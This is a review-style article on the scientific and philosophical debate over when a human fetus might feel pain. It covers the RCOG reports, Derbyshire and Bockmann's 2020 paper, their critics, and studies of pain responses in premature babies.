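# Fetal pain and precaution: Derbyshire and Bockmann's "Reconsidering fetal pain" and Birch's The Edge of Sentience

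## Fetal pain and the 24-week view before 2020

Doctors, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether a human fetus can feel pain and, if so, from what stage of pregnancy. For many years, medical bodies usually said that pain is impossible before about 24 weeks because the fetal brain does not yet have the necessary connections. Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist at the National University of Singapore who has used brain imaging to study pain, long held that view or a stricter one. John Bockmann, of the US Army at Fort Drum, New York, took up the subject for a master's degree in 2016 and wrote to Derbyshire. The two hold opposing views on abortion, but in their 2020 paper, "Reconsidering fetal pain", they argued that a simple form of pain may be possible well before 24 weeks. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used their estimate as a starting point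 for debating precautions in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). His book is about beings whose sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is uncertain.

### From skin to cortex

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing pain from nociception, which is the detection and nervous transmission of harmful stimuli. *Fetal Pain*, an influential 2005 review by Lee, Ralston and colleagues, defined pain as a subjective sensory and emotional experience that requires consciousness. Nociception does not require consciousness. After a spinal cord injury, a patient's leg may pull away from a pin that the patient cannot feel. An amputee, by contrast, may feel pain in a missing foot.

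In an adult, a harmful stimulus excites the endings of a sensory nerve cell in the skin, and that cell sends a signal to the spinal cord. There the signal can pass through a connecting cell to a motor nerve cell, which makes the muscle contract and the limb withdraw. The signal can also travel up the spinal cord to the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals, and on to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. According to Lee and colleagues, conscious pain is possible only if the signal reaches the cortex.

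The parts of the route develop from the outside inwards. Clinicians date them by gestational age, which counts weeks from the first day of the last menstrual period and so runs about two weeks ahead of the time since conception. Ages here are gestational unless marked otherwise. Most of the dates below come from Lee and colleagues. The date for the link between spinal cord and thalamus comes from *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026), a review by two Israeli obstetricians.

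| Part of the pathway | Approximate gestational age | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve endings in the skin | 7.5 weeks around the mouth, 10 on the palms, 15 on the abdomen | Lee and colleagues |
| Reflex loop through the spinal cord | 8 weeks, in response to harmless touch | Lee and colleagues |
| Fibres from spinal cord to thalamus | from 15 weeks | Dominsky and Solt |
| Fibres from thalamus to subplate | 20 to 22 weeks | Lee and colleagues |
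| First fibres from thalamus to cortex | 23 to 24 weeks | Lee and colleagues |
| Consistent electrical response of the cortex to signals from the body | 29 weeks | Lee and colleagues |

The subplate is a temporary layer just beneath the developing cortex, where fibres from the thalamus pause for some weeks before growing into the cortex. From there, they could in principle pass signals to the cortex, but as of 2005 no human study had found such working connections.

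The 24-week view depends on the date at which fibres reach the cortex, which is often repeated but rests on few specimens. Nobody had traced the human fibres that carry pain specifically, so Lee and colleagues inferred their timing from fibres that serve other functions. One team had examined the visual pathway in eight fetuses and dated the arrival of its fibres to between 23 and 27 weeks, based on one fetus of 26 weeks. Another found fibres entering the auditory cortex in a single specimen of 24 weeks. A third team, studying twelve specimens, saw fibres in the prefrontal cortex of one premature baby of 29 weeks. From such cases Lee and colleagues estimated a range of 23 to 30 weeks. Twenty-four weeks is near the early end of that range, so it is a cautious choice if the cortex is necessary for pain. If it is not, the date at which fibres reach the cortex is no guide to when a fetus can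 feel pain.

The fibres must also work, so Lee and colleagues looked for signs of function in recordings from premature babies. The cortex responds distinctly and constantly to stimulation of the body at about 29 weeks, and the first electrical pattern of wakefulness appears at about 30. They concluded that fetal pain is unlikely before the third trimester, which begins at about 28 weeks, later than the 24-week threshold that became standard.

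### Stress in newborns and fetuses

Doctors once doubted that even newborns feel pain. Dominsky and Solt recount that as late as the 1980s, many clinicians performed invasive procedures on newborns without adequate pain relief, citing the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that newborns felt no pain.

Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues tested the practice in a randomised trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1987. Sixteen premature babies needed an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts after birth. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and curare, which paralyses the muscles. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The other eight had markedly larger rises in adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones, and more circulatory and metabolic complications after surgery. A review that Anand wrote with P. R. Hickey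 the same year helped persuade the profession that surgery without adequate anaesthesia was unjustified.

The trial was small, with sixteen babies, but it mattered because fentanyl seemed to help them whether or not they had felt pain, so surgeons no longer had to settle that question before giving it. The question stayed open because the glands and nerves that release stress hormones can do so without the cortex. Lee and colleagues point out that cortisol and beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, rise during ordinary exercise. In adults, the hormonal response to surgery may persist even when drugs control the pain well.

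The same problem soon arose with fetuses. Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020) write in *Fetal pain and abortion* that in the early 1990s, pregnant patients in London asked their surgeons whether a needle would hurt the fetus. Because a fetus cannot report pain, the surgeons measured its hormones.

Giannakoulopoulos, Fisk and their colleagues compared two ways of reaching fetal blood with a needle. One is through the fetal abdomen, which has nerves, to the umbilical vein inside the liver. The other is where the cord joins the placenta, which has no nerves. Both procedures enter the womb, so a difference in the fetus's response should reflect the injury to the fetus rather than the disturbance. Mohamed, Reissland and Anand, in *An evidence-based discussion of fetal pain and stress*, describe two such studies, one of fetuses between 23 and 34 weeks and the other between 18 and 37 weeks. They report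 that needling through the abdomen raised cortisol, noradrenaline and beta-endorphin within ten minutes, while needling at the cord produced no hormonal response.

Lee and colleagues describe a less sharp contrast. The rises were greater with the liver vein than with the cord, but noradrenaline may also increase after a transfusion through the cord. Blood flow to the fetal brain also increases when a needle crosses the abdomen, as early as 16 weeks. However, Lee and colleagues note that the fetus responds similarly to a shortage of oxygen, and that this response protects the brain and need not involve pain.

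Fisk's group later gave fetuses fentanyl directly before inserting a needle into the liver vein. In their reviews, Mohamed and colleagues write that the hormonal and circulatory responses were absent, while Dominsky and Solt write only that the drug significantly reduced them. Even a partial reduction suggests that the response travels along pathways that opioids can dampen. But opioids act on the spinal cord and brainstem as well as on higher parts of the brain, so a smaller hormonal response does not show whether the drug took away an experience or only interrupted a reflex.

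Dominsky and Solt place the earliest of these responses at 18 to 20 weeks, several weeks before fibres from the thalamus enter the cortex. This could mean that pain does not need the cortex, or that stress hormones can rise without pain. The needling studies do not show which interpretation is right, and researchers have mostly chosen between them based on what they already believed about the cortex.

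### Derbyshire's early position

In the 1990s Derbyshire rejected the terms of this argument. Maria Fitzgerald of University College London had concluded, in a review of the evidence for the UK's Department of Health, that pain requires connections between the thalamus and cortex, which first appear in the 17th week of life and are largely complete by the 26th. Derbyshire and Furedi called "fetal pain" a misnomer in *Do fetuses feel pain?* (*British Medical Journal*, 1996). Derbyshire applied this to every stage of pregnancy, saying in Times Higher Education's *Can a foetus feel pain?* that whether a fetus feels pain "hinges not on its biological development but on its conscious development".

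A fuller version came ten years later, when the US Congress was considering a bill to make doctors offer pain relief for the fetus before abortions after 22 weeks, with fines of up to $100,000. In *Can fetuses feel pain?*, Derbyshire (2006) examined 7, 18 and 26 weeks, the ages at which others had proposed that pain begins. Derbyshire granted that the nervous system changes remarkably at each age, and that the circuitry for processing pain can be considered complete, though immature, by 26 weeks. But Derbyshire argued that this does not show that the fetus experiences anything, because anatomy does not account for subjectivity or the conscious content of pain. According to a summary in Medical News Today, Derbyshire held that this content depends on a mind, which develops only outside the womb, through the infant's own actions and its interactions with caregivers. On this view, a fetus cannot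 feel pain at any age.

The University of Birmingham's *Can a Fetus feel pain?* quotes Derbyshire as saying that the absence of fetal pain does not settle the morality of abortion, but is a strong argument against laws that would require painkilling injections for the fetus.

The argument holds if pain requires a mind of that kind. But if a history of dealing with caregivers is necessary, newborns do not feel pain either, since a baby has no more of that history in the first hour after birth than in the hour before. Dominsky and Solt report that Derbyshire at one point put the necessary development at about 12 months after birth. Anand's trial does not refute the claim that newborns feel no pain, because it measured hormones and complications, but few people who have watched a newborn during a blood test will find that claim easy to accept. And if an infant has to learn what pain is before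 it can feel any, it is hard to see what it could learn from, unless it first feels some rawer unpleasantness. Many people mean that rawer state when they talk about pain in a baby.

Derbyshire still used anatomy, but only to set a lower limit on when pain is possible. *Foetal pain?* (Derbyshire, 2010) called the search for such a limit sensible, since pain must require some minimum of neural development, and reported general agreement that this minimum is in place by 24 weeks. This is compatible with the earlier papers, because a fetus lacks the necessary wiring before 24 weeks and may still lack the necessary mind once the wiring is there.

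### The report of 2010

The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the professional body for those specialties in the UK, gave the 24-week view its best-known statement in June 2010. The report, which Birch would later criticise, updated one from 1997, and Derbyshire sat on the panel that produced it. Its main argument is short:

1. A fetus can feel pain only if its cortex processes the signals.
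2. Before 24 weeks the cortex lacks the connections through which those signals would arrive.
3. Therefore a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Anatomical studies support the second premise to within a week or two, though their small samples leave some uncertainty. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which no dissection of fetal tissue could establish because it is a claim about what consciousness requires.

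Ward Platt (2011), a specialist in newborn care in Newcastle who supported the UK's abortion law, attacked the report on roughly this ground in *Fetal awareness and fetal pain*. Ward Platt thought the college had put theory ahead of observation. As a medical student, Ward Platt was taught that taking marrow from a bone is painless once the bone's surface is numb, because there are no nerve endings inside. But patients found it very painful, and better techniques later revealed the nerves. The comparison is limited because those patients, unlike fetuses, could say that it hurt.

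Ward Platt's stronger evidence came from intensive care. Babies born at 23, 24 and 25 weeks behave and respond in much the same way, with no particular change at 24. Staff treat all of them for pain, partly on evidence that early pain has effects lasting well into childhood. Ward Platt asked why a fetus of 23 weeks should be different. The college argued that a baby's movements do not prove that the cortex is at work, because premature babies of 24 to 30 weeks react to a heel prick with the same movements even when severe damage has cut the pathways to the higher brain. Ward Platt accepted this, but replied that it does not show that babies with an intact cortex feel nothing, and that the possibility of pain is reason enough to treat it. Ward Platt did not dispute the college's practical recommendations, which included considering pain relief for the fetus before invasive procedures after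 24 weeks.

### The argument from sleep

The college had another reason to discount evidence from premature babies. It held that the fetus "never experiences a state of true wakefulness" and that the chemical environment of the womb keeps it continuously asleep or sedated. The supposed sedatives include adenosine, progesterone and prostaglandins, all present in fetal blood. If this is right, birth changes the baby's state of consciousness, so a premature baby in an incubator is poor evidence about a fetus of the same age. This argument also covers more of pregnancy than the anatomical one, because it would make pain unlikely right up to birth.

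The idea that the fetus is never awake came largely from work by David Mellor and colleagues, who found no strong evidence that it is awake "even transiently" (quoted in O&G Magazine). Ward Platt followed the report's references back to the original research and found that the direct evidence came from sheep and one or two other experimental animals. The idea has kept some support for farm animals. In *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals*, a 2017 scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bicout and colleagues put the likelihood that livestock fetuses in the last third of gestation lack conscious perception at 66 to 99%. Their reasons included chemical inhibition of the brain. These figures are expert judgements, and the same experts gave the opposite view a likelihood of 1 to 33%.

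Human fetuses seem to wake. Dominsky and Solt cite work by Carlo Bellieni and colleagues, who found that fetuses are awake about 9 to 21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy and that sound and vibration can rouse them. O&G Magazine gives a fairly close figure, with sleep accounting for about 95% of the brain's electrical activity near term, so part of the disagreement is about how to classify a small remainder. Reactions to stimuli are weaker evidence of waking. Every fetus reacted to sound in a study by Kiuchi and colleagues, described in the Society for Pediatric Pain Medicine's *Pediatric Pain Measurement*, but sleepers also react to sound. In any case, sedation is different from pain relief, since a lightly sedated patient may still stir at the first cut.

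All this is strong evidence against the claim that the fetus is always asleep in late pregnancy. It is much weaker evidence about a fetus of 20 weeks, because the observations of waking come from the final weeks of pregnancy and the electrical pattern of wakefulness first appears in premature babies at about 30 weeks. It affects the argument about younger fetuses indirectly, because without the claim of continuous sedation the college no longer had a general reason to disregard evidence from babies born at 23 weeks and had to rely on its argument about the cortex.

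## Derbyshire and Bockmann's 2020 case for earlier pain

Bockmann first emailed Derbyshire after reading a 2008 *New York Times* article in which Derbyshire seemed to have softened his position on when newborns begin to feel pain. The email started three years of discussion, which Derbyshire and Bockmann describe in their blog post. One of them thinks abortion is necessary for women's health and autonomy, while the other thinks it violates the medical duty to do no harm and wants it restricted. They do not say who holds which view, but Derbyshire had advised pro-choice charities in Britain and the United States without pay, which suggests that he holds the first. Both thought that people should judge the evidence on fetal pain separately from the morality of abortion. Campaigners still took an interest in their work. Right To Life UK's *Large turnout of MPs hear evidence from experts on fetal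 pain* describes Derbyshire and Bockmann presenting their evidence at a meeting hosted by the All-Party Parliamentary Pro-Life Group.

The college's 2010 argument had two premises: that pain needs the cortex, and that the cortex lacks the necessary connections before 24 weeks. Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020) challenged both. They also argued that the pain a fetus might feel is simpler than the pain adults report.

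### Whether pain needs the cortex

Much of the evidence that pain needs the cortex came from brain scans. When adults feel pain, a set of regions called the pain matrix usually becomes active. It includes the thalamus and two areas of cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate, that many researchers have linked to the unpleasantness of pain. Derbyshire and Bockmann rely on two studies that seem to show that pain and activity in these regions don't always occur together.

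Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people born unable to feel pain and four people of similar age who could feel it. The pain-free pair had mutations that disable a sodium channel in sensory nerve cells. McDermott and colleagues found that people with such mutations lack working nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, but have a normal sense of touch. The researchers pressed a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each, and asked them to rate the sensation and any pain out of ten. Both groups felt the stimulus about equally strongly, with ratings of 4.6 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the comparison group. The comparison group rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt none. Yet the pain matrix responded in both groups,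 with no significant difference between them.

Salomons and colleagues concluded only that activity in the pain matrix is not specific to pain, so doctors and drug developers should be wary of treating it as a sign of pain. The study included only six people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Tor Wager, a neuroscientist at the University of Colorado, said in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the team should have measured how brain activity changed as the stimulus became more painful, and compared that change between the groups. Even at face value, the result shows that these regions can be active without pain, not that pain can occur without the cortex.

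Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested whether pain survives the loss of these regions. Their patient, whom they call Roger, had a viral brain infection at 28 that destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. At 55 he put a hand into circulating water at 0°C on four days. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him whether the water would be icy or warm. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the four cold trials and came close in the other. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In warm water he reported almost no pain.

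The insula and anterior cingulate are therefore not necessary for pain, at least in a brain that has had 27 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues suspect that Roger's brain did reorganise, but point out that if other regions can take over, the lost ones were not strictly necessary. However, Roger still had most of his cortex, including the main areas that receive touch. The team listed these areas, along with the brainstem and thalamus, as possible sources of his pain. Derbyshire and Bockmann go further than Roger's case supports when they write in their blog post that "pain can be experienced without the cortex", as critics later objected. They are more guarded in their paper, where they call the two studies "certainly not definitive".

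### The subplate as a substitute

Derbyshire and Bockmann argue that even if pain needs something like a cortex, the subplate might fill that role earlier in pregnancy. They say the first fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate at 12 weeks. One of their sources is a review by Kostović and Judaš, *The development of the subplate and thalamocortical connections in human fetal brain*, which draws on a collection of more than 500 prenatal brains. Other estimates are later. Lee and colleagues gave 20 to 22 weeks, and *A molecular neuroanatomical study of the developing human neocortex* (2008) puts the arrival of fibres from the thalamus at 17 weeks after conception, or about 19 weeks of gestation.

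Derbyshire and Bockmann cited a study of hearing in ferrets as evidence that such connections work. Ferrets begin to hear only about 32 days after birth, according to *The Ferret as a Model System for Neocortex Development and Evolution*, so researchers can observe in a young animal what happens in humans before birth. In 2017 Jessica Wess, Patrick Kanold and two colleagues played tones to anaesthetised ferrets and recorded from nerve cells in the part of the brain that processes sound. According to Mukherjee and Kanold's *Changing subplate circuits* (2023), the subplate responded 23 days after birth, when the ear canals were still closed and the tones had to be fairly loud, at 64 to 94 decibels. It responded at an earlier age than the cortical layer that receives fibres from the thalamus in adults, and it contained a rough map of pitch, like the one in the mature auditory cortex. Kanold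 called the subplate a "functional scaffolding" in the University of Maryland's *UMD Neuroscientists Identify Source of Early Brain Activity*. Researchers had previously assumed that it had no part in carrying sensory signals.

Derbyshire and Bockmann argue that all the senses develop similarly and involve the subplate, so the human subplate probably contains a map of the body, much as the ferret's contains a map of pitch. They acknowledge that future studies could test this directly. But in the next paragraph they write that there is already "good evidence" that the connections appearing at about 12 weeks are functional and equivalent to those that reach the cortex at about 24 weeks.

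The ferret study does not support that much. Extending its findings from hearing to touch is reasonable, because about fifty years ago researchers recorded early brain responses when they stimulated the bodies of fetal sheep and dogs, in experiments that Mukherjee and Kanold review. Extending the findings to 12 weeks is much harder to justify. Rhodri Cusack, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who commented on the study for the University of Maryland, related it to premature babies in the third trimester. On Dominsky and Solt's dates, fibres from the spinal cord reach the thalamus only from 15 weeks, so at 12 weeks a signal from the skin would apparently have no way of reaching the subplate through the thalamus, even if the connection between the two were ready.

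A response in the subplate is also not necessarily an experience. The ferrets were under anaesthetic when their subplate cells responded, so such responses probably do not require feeling. When researchers examined subplate tissue from dead human fetuses of 16 to 22 weeks, they found bursts of firing. Those cells can evidently be active, but researchers cannot tell from isolated tissue whether they respond to injury.

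### Pain without reflection

Neither argument would support earlier pain if pain required self-awareness, since few people think an 18-week fetus reflects on its condition. Since 1979, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), a professional body for pain researchers and clinicians, had defined pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with real or possible injury to the body, or that people describe as if there were such an injury. The IASP added in a note that pain is always subjective and that each person learns to use the word through injuries in early life. Many readers took this to mean that someone in pain must be aware of being in pain.

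The definition is useful for patients who hurt without visible injury, because doctors can accept their pain as real. But Derbyshire and Bockmann argue that it sets too high a standard for a fetus. They distinguish being in pain from knowing that one is in pain, and propose that a fetus could be in pain without knowing it. Derbyshire could keep the earlier account of adult pain, in which memory, understanding and a sense of self shape the experience, while also allowing a simpler kind of pain that needs none of them.

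Derbyshire and Bockmann admit that this simpler pain is hard to describe. An adult sees red as part of something, such as a sunset or a traffic signal, and brings memories and expectations to it. An adult also feels pain in a particular place, such as an arm or a leg, and pain from a thorn means something different from pain from a spear. It is not obvious what remains without all this. Derbyshire and Bockmann say only that the fetus would have a pain that "just is", with "no further comprehension of the experience, only an immediate apprehension".

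They compare this with the view that an animal may feel something bodily without regarding it as unpleasant, or as anything at all. The comparison is awkward for them because a sensation that is not unpleasant is not pain in the sense that matters to sentience, and there would be little reason to give a drug to prevent it. They could have replied that a sensation can be unpleasant even if the creature feeling it forms no opinion about it, as most people would say of a newborn's pain. Instead, they say that acting as if we were certain that a fetus feels nothing "flirts with a moral recklessness". Derbyshire would criticise this kind of precautionary argument in 2026.

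### Four claims about timing

Derbyshire and Bockmann make several claims about when pain might begin, and these differ in strength.

| Claim | Gestational age | Main support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience cannot definitively rule out pain | before 24 weeks | doubts about the need for the cortex, and early connections to the subplate |
| The evidence "points towards" an unreflective pain | from as early as 12 weeks | first fibres from the thalamus to the subplate |
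| Abortion carries no "meaningful likelihood" of pain for the fetus | before 13 weeks | no separate argument |
| There is good evidence of a working connection from body to brain | after 18 weeks | a 1994 study of stress hormones after needling |

The statements about 12 and 13 weeks do not fit together well. If the evidence points towards pain from 12 weeks, an abortion a few days later should carry some likelihood of pain. Derbyshire and Bockmann reduce the conflict by adding that development is continuous, that 12 weeks is not a sharp boundary, and that some evidence suggests a later start, for which they cite a study of how nerve cells in the fetal spinal cord mature. The most consistent reading is that they consider pain conceivable from 12 weeks but not likely at that age. The 13-week line also matters in practice because more than 90% of abortions in high-income countries with fairly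 liberal laws take place before it.

A larger problem is that Derbyshire and Bockmann move from "cannot rule out" to "points towards". Most of the paper gives reasons to doubt an argument against fetal pain, and these are not in themselves evidence that a fetus feels pain. The doubts about the cortex do support the claim that neuroscience cannot rule out pain before 24 weeks. The claim about 18 weeks is also fairly well supported, because a rise in cortisol after a needle puncture suggests that signals from the body have reached the parts of the brain that control hormones. But a working connection does not show that the fetus experiences anything, and the paper offers little evidence that pain at 12 weeks is more likely than not.

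### Pain relief in later abortions

Derbyshire and Bockmann think the possibility of fetal pain changes little for fetal surgery. Surgeons already give the fetus anaesthetics and painkillers, partly to keep it still and its circulation stable, and the benefit of treatment could justify the pain if the fetus did feel some. In an abortion, the fetus gets no such benefit, and the doctors' patient is the pregnant woman.

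How much pain a later abortion might cause depends on the method. In dilatation and evacuation, the most common surgical technique, the surgeon removes the fetus in pieces with forceps, which may injure it repeatedly before it dies. If a doctor first gives a lethal injection, any pain should end with the injection. If drugs induce the abortion without such an injection, the pressure of labour may reach harmful levels, but Derbyshire and Bockmann doubt that it exceeds that of a normal birth at term.

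Both authors conclude that it is reasonable to consider pain relief for the fetus in later abortions. They recognise that a new procedure could bring risks for the woman, which clinicians and patients would have to weigh. They also consider that the painkiller itself might hurt the fetus, perhaps by burning as it spreads, but think this very unlikely because the drugs leave the fetus still and slow its heart rate.

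Derbyshire and Bockmann disagree about when a fetus should be given pain relief during an abortion. One would leave the decision to the clinical team and the woman, who could consider the procedure, the fetus's age and their own consciences. The other would make pain relief and anaesthesia standard for second-trimester abortions, especially after 18 weeks.

### Derbyshire's talk in Riga

Two years later Derbyshire was relying more on structures below the cortex. The slides for a talk in Riga, Derbyshire (2022), *What We Can Say About “Fetal Pain”*, discuss Roger and the two pain-free people again and add older evidence. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated about 800 places in the sensory cortex and generally failed to produce pain, and other surgeons damaged large portions of the cortex without abolishing pain. Derbyshire now argues from what feelings are for, and no longer from the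 subplate.

On this account, a box jellyfish does not need to feel anything, because a given touch always produces the same movement. A kestrel hovering in the wind has to compare its position with the one it is aiming for and correct the difference. Derbyshire asks why it would move one way rather than another if it felt nothing. Pain, too, is basically an instruction to move, such as "Get off that hot plate!" Derbyshire takes the brainstem and midbrain to be the smallest brain system that can make these comparisons. In the second trimester the fetus seems to control some of its movements. It reaches towards its eyes and mouth, and prefers to touch the parts of its body with the most nerve endings.

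These movements are good evidence that the fetus uses touch to guide its hands, but weaker evidence that it feels anything, since a thermostat also compares the actual temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

Derbyshire concluded that the research allows for a fetal pain that is "unknowable but 'there'" at some point in the second trimester, once the structures below the cortex are working. The case for pain in the first trimester faces "significant difficulty", because the nerves that detect harm develop only between about 8 and 16 weeks. Derbyshire's example of a feeling without concepts is a dog excited in the snow. The dog does not know what snow is, so it cannot be excited about snow as a child would be.

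Derbyshire also accepted that the idea might be nonsense, and that a feeling nobody can find may not be a feeling at all. Either way, Derbyshire argued, such raw and unknowable pain is not enough to justify changes in the law or clinical practice. Decisions about pain relief could rest with "the conscience and wisdom of those involved", much as one of the two authors had proposed in 2020.

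## Replies from pain scientists and medical bodies since 2021

In Britain, the Pro-Life APPG (2020), a group of MPs and peers, cited the 2020 paper alongside the articles of 1996 and 2006 in which Derbyshire had denied fetal pain. In the United States, Mississippi drew on the paper in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about its ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. On 24 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for Mississippi and overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights across the country since 1973.

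Salomons and Iannetti, whose experiments Derbyshire and Bockmann cited, objected that Mississippi had misread their work. In *Fetal pain and its relevance to abortion policy* (2022), they write that much of the state's "mounting evidence" that pain does not need the cortex came from Derbyshire and Bockmann. They had already signed a brief to the Court against the state's claims, along with 25 other pain scientists, the US Association for the Study of Pain and two obstetric bodies. After the ruling, they expected the claim to return in state elections, where an appeal to voters' protective instincts could matter more than a legal argument.

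### What the reply refutes

Salomons and Iannetti point out that the brain-scan studies were designed to test whether activity in the pain matrix is specific to pain, not whether pain needs the cortex. They cite their scans of people who cannot feel pain and an earlier study in which the matrix responded to harmless sights and sounds. Neither result shows that pain can occur without that activity.

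They raise two reservations about Roger, the patient with brain damage. He kept much of his cortex, and his brain had nearly three decades to adapt before the test. Feinstein's team had already discussed both points.

These objections show that the two studies do not establish that pain can occur without the cortex, but they leave open the weaker claim that pain before 24 weeks is possible. Salomons and Iannetti conclude that a fetus is incapable of pain before its cortex develops, which follows only if the cortex is necessary for pain. They base that premise on a long-standing consensus among pain scientists and offer no new experiment. Weaknesses in the two studies do not show that the premise is true. Salomons and Iannetti also do not discuss the subplate, on which Derbyshire and Bockmann had based half their case.

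In places, Salomons and Iannetti grant that a fetus may feel something and insist only that it differs from what an adult feels. Derbyshire and Bockmann would agree, since they had proposed a pain without reflection or understanding. The objection is more damaging to Mississippi's argument, because in the lower court the state had cited a definition of pain as an aversive response to a harmful stimulus, which a fruit fly would meet. Salomons and Iannetti object to using so low a standard and then inviting the public to imagine that the fetus feels the kind of pain they feel themselves.

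Salomons and Iannetti describe the state's claim as pain from 12 weeks after conception, or about 14 weeks of gestation, which is two weeks later than the 12 weeks of gestation Derbyshire and Bockmann wrote of. Both ages fall before Mississippi's 15-week limit, so the difference hardly affected the legal argument. It matters more to the anatomical argument, because some reviewers think that fibres from the spinal cord reach the thalamus only at about 15 weeks.

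### The college's review of 2022

Meanwhile, the RCOG was reconsidering its 2010 report. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the review group expected to finish by the end of 2022. The RCOG published the resulting *Fetal Awareness Evidence Review* (2022) that December, and Birch later criticised it too.

In 2010 the college had held that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks. In 2022 it gave a later age but made a weaker claim, calling pain before 28 weeks "unlikely". Dominsky and Solt note that the college also no longer relied on the idea that the womb keeps the fetus permanently sedated. The new wording is compatible with the most modest claim in the 2020 paper, that neuroscience cannot definitively rule out pain before 24 weeks.

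In *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, Maria Fitzgerald (2024) explained the reviewers' reasoning to a conference of abortion and contraception professionals. The reviewers had asked when even "the most immediate and limited" experience of pain might begin, so they were not holding the fetus to an adult standard. They thought the circuits for pain mature first in the spinal cord and last in the cortex. A fetus moves from about 7.5 weeks, but the spinal cord and brainstem produce these early movements without any stimulus. In the second trimester, a fetus may pull away from a needle, which Fitzgerald treats as a reflex.

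Fitzgerald answers the argument about the subplate by saying that the subplate's early connections with the thalamus are "instructional rather than sensory". They produce spontaneous activity that the cortex needs in order to develop. Signals from the senses begin to drive the cortex's activity only at about 30 to 31 weeks. This is a reasonable account of what the subplate is for, but it is hard to reconcile with the ferrets whose subplate cells responded to tones. Perhaps such responses help to organise the cortex without producing any experience.

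### Heel lances in premature babies

The college's other evidence came from premature babies, who often need blood tests. When a nurse pricks a baby's heel with a small blade called a lance, researchers compare the baby's reaction with its reaction to something harmless. Fitzgerald argued that if the two reactions look the same, they are general responses to a stimulus on the body and not evidence of pain.

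In *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes*, Cornelissen, Fabrizi, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013) made one such comparison in babies less than 14 days old. They recorded the electrical activity of a thigh muscle that bends the leg. Every baby withdrew from the lance for more than four seconds. According to Fitzgerald, premature babies showed the same reflex to a touch, and the responses to touch and lance differed significantly only at term.

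Thill (2023), in *The fetal pain paradox*, gives figures that complicate this result. All the babies withdrew from the lance, but only 29% of the premature ones withdrew from the harmless stimulus. When they did, the movement was as large as the one the lance produced. The premature babies' responses to the two stimuli therefore differed in frequency but not in size.

The figure of 33 weeks comes from a study of babies' facial expressions. Green, Hartley and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation*, filmed 105 babies between 28 and 41 weeks during a blood test they needed anyway. Before the test, the team held the device used to prick the skin against the baby's heel but turned it 90 degrees, so that it clicked and the blade came out without touching the skin. Observers who did not know which event they were watching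 looked for a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a deepened fold beside the nose in the 30 seconds after each event.

Overall, 69% of the babies grimaced after the lance and 24% after the harmless click. Below 32 weeks, the proportions overlapped substantially. They began to separate at 33.0 weeks, when the researchers' model gave a 95% probability that more babies responded to the lance than to the click. The brain recordings changed at around the same age. One of eight babies under 32 weeks showed a pattern specific to the lance, compared with 27 of 33 babies older than 33.9 weeks.

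The result for the youngest babies is less clear than a threshold of 33 weeks implies. The 26 babies under 32 weeks grimaced for a median of 2.35 seconds longer after the lance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the uncertainty ranged from about one second shorter to eight seconds longer, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the 7.85 seconds it found in older babies.

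Fitzgerald also describes the comparison as a light touch. Green and colleagues say it was not comparable to a nurse's touch, because it reproduced everything about the lance except the cut. They mention an earlier study that did use a nurse's touch and found different facial expressions at 26 to 31 weeks. They also think a more painful procedure, such as inserting a chest drain, might produce a difference at a younger age.

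A later study by the same Oxford group found a difference below 33 weeks by measuring more than the face. In *Premature infants display discriminable behavioral, physiological, and brain responses*, van der Vaart, Hartley and colleagues (2021) trained a computer model on recordings from 47 babies. The model used facial expressions, heart rate, leg movements and brain activity to classify each recording as following either a lance or a harmless click. They then tested it on another 23 babies from Oxford and 74 from University College London, whose recordings Fitzgerald had helped to collect.

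The model was right 76 to 84% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. For babies of 28 to 31 weeks, it was right 78% of the time in one set of recordings and 79% in the other. Only 19 babies in the study were under 31 weeks, and the margins of error for this age group ran from just under 60% to nearly 100%, still above chance. The team also found a brain wave at 30 to 33 weeks that followed the lance but not the click. Five years earlier, in *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity* (2016), Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues had dated the first patterns specific to harmful stimuli to about 35 weeks.

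### What a failure to discriminate shows

A baby who grimaces equally at a lance and at a click may feel nothing in either case or may find both unpleasant, according to Green and colleagues. Doctors could give very premature babies fewer painkillers if they feel nothing, but might need to consider pain relief for procedures that don't bother older babies if they find both unpleasant. Green and colleagues state that their data do not address when infants can first perceive pain.

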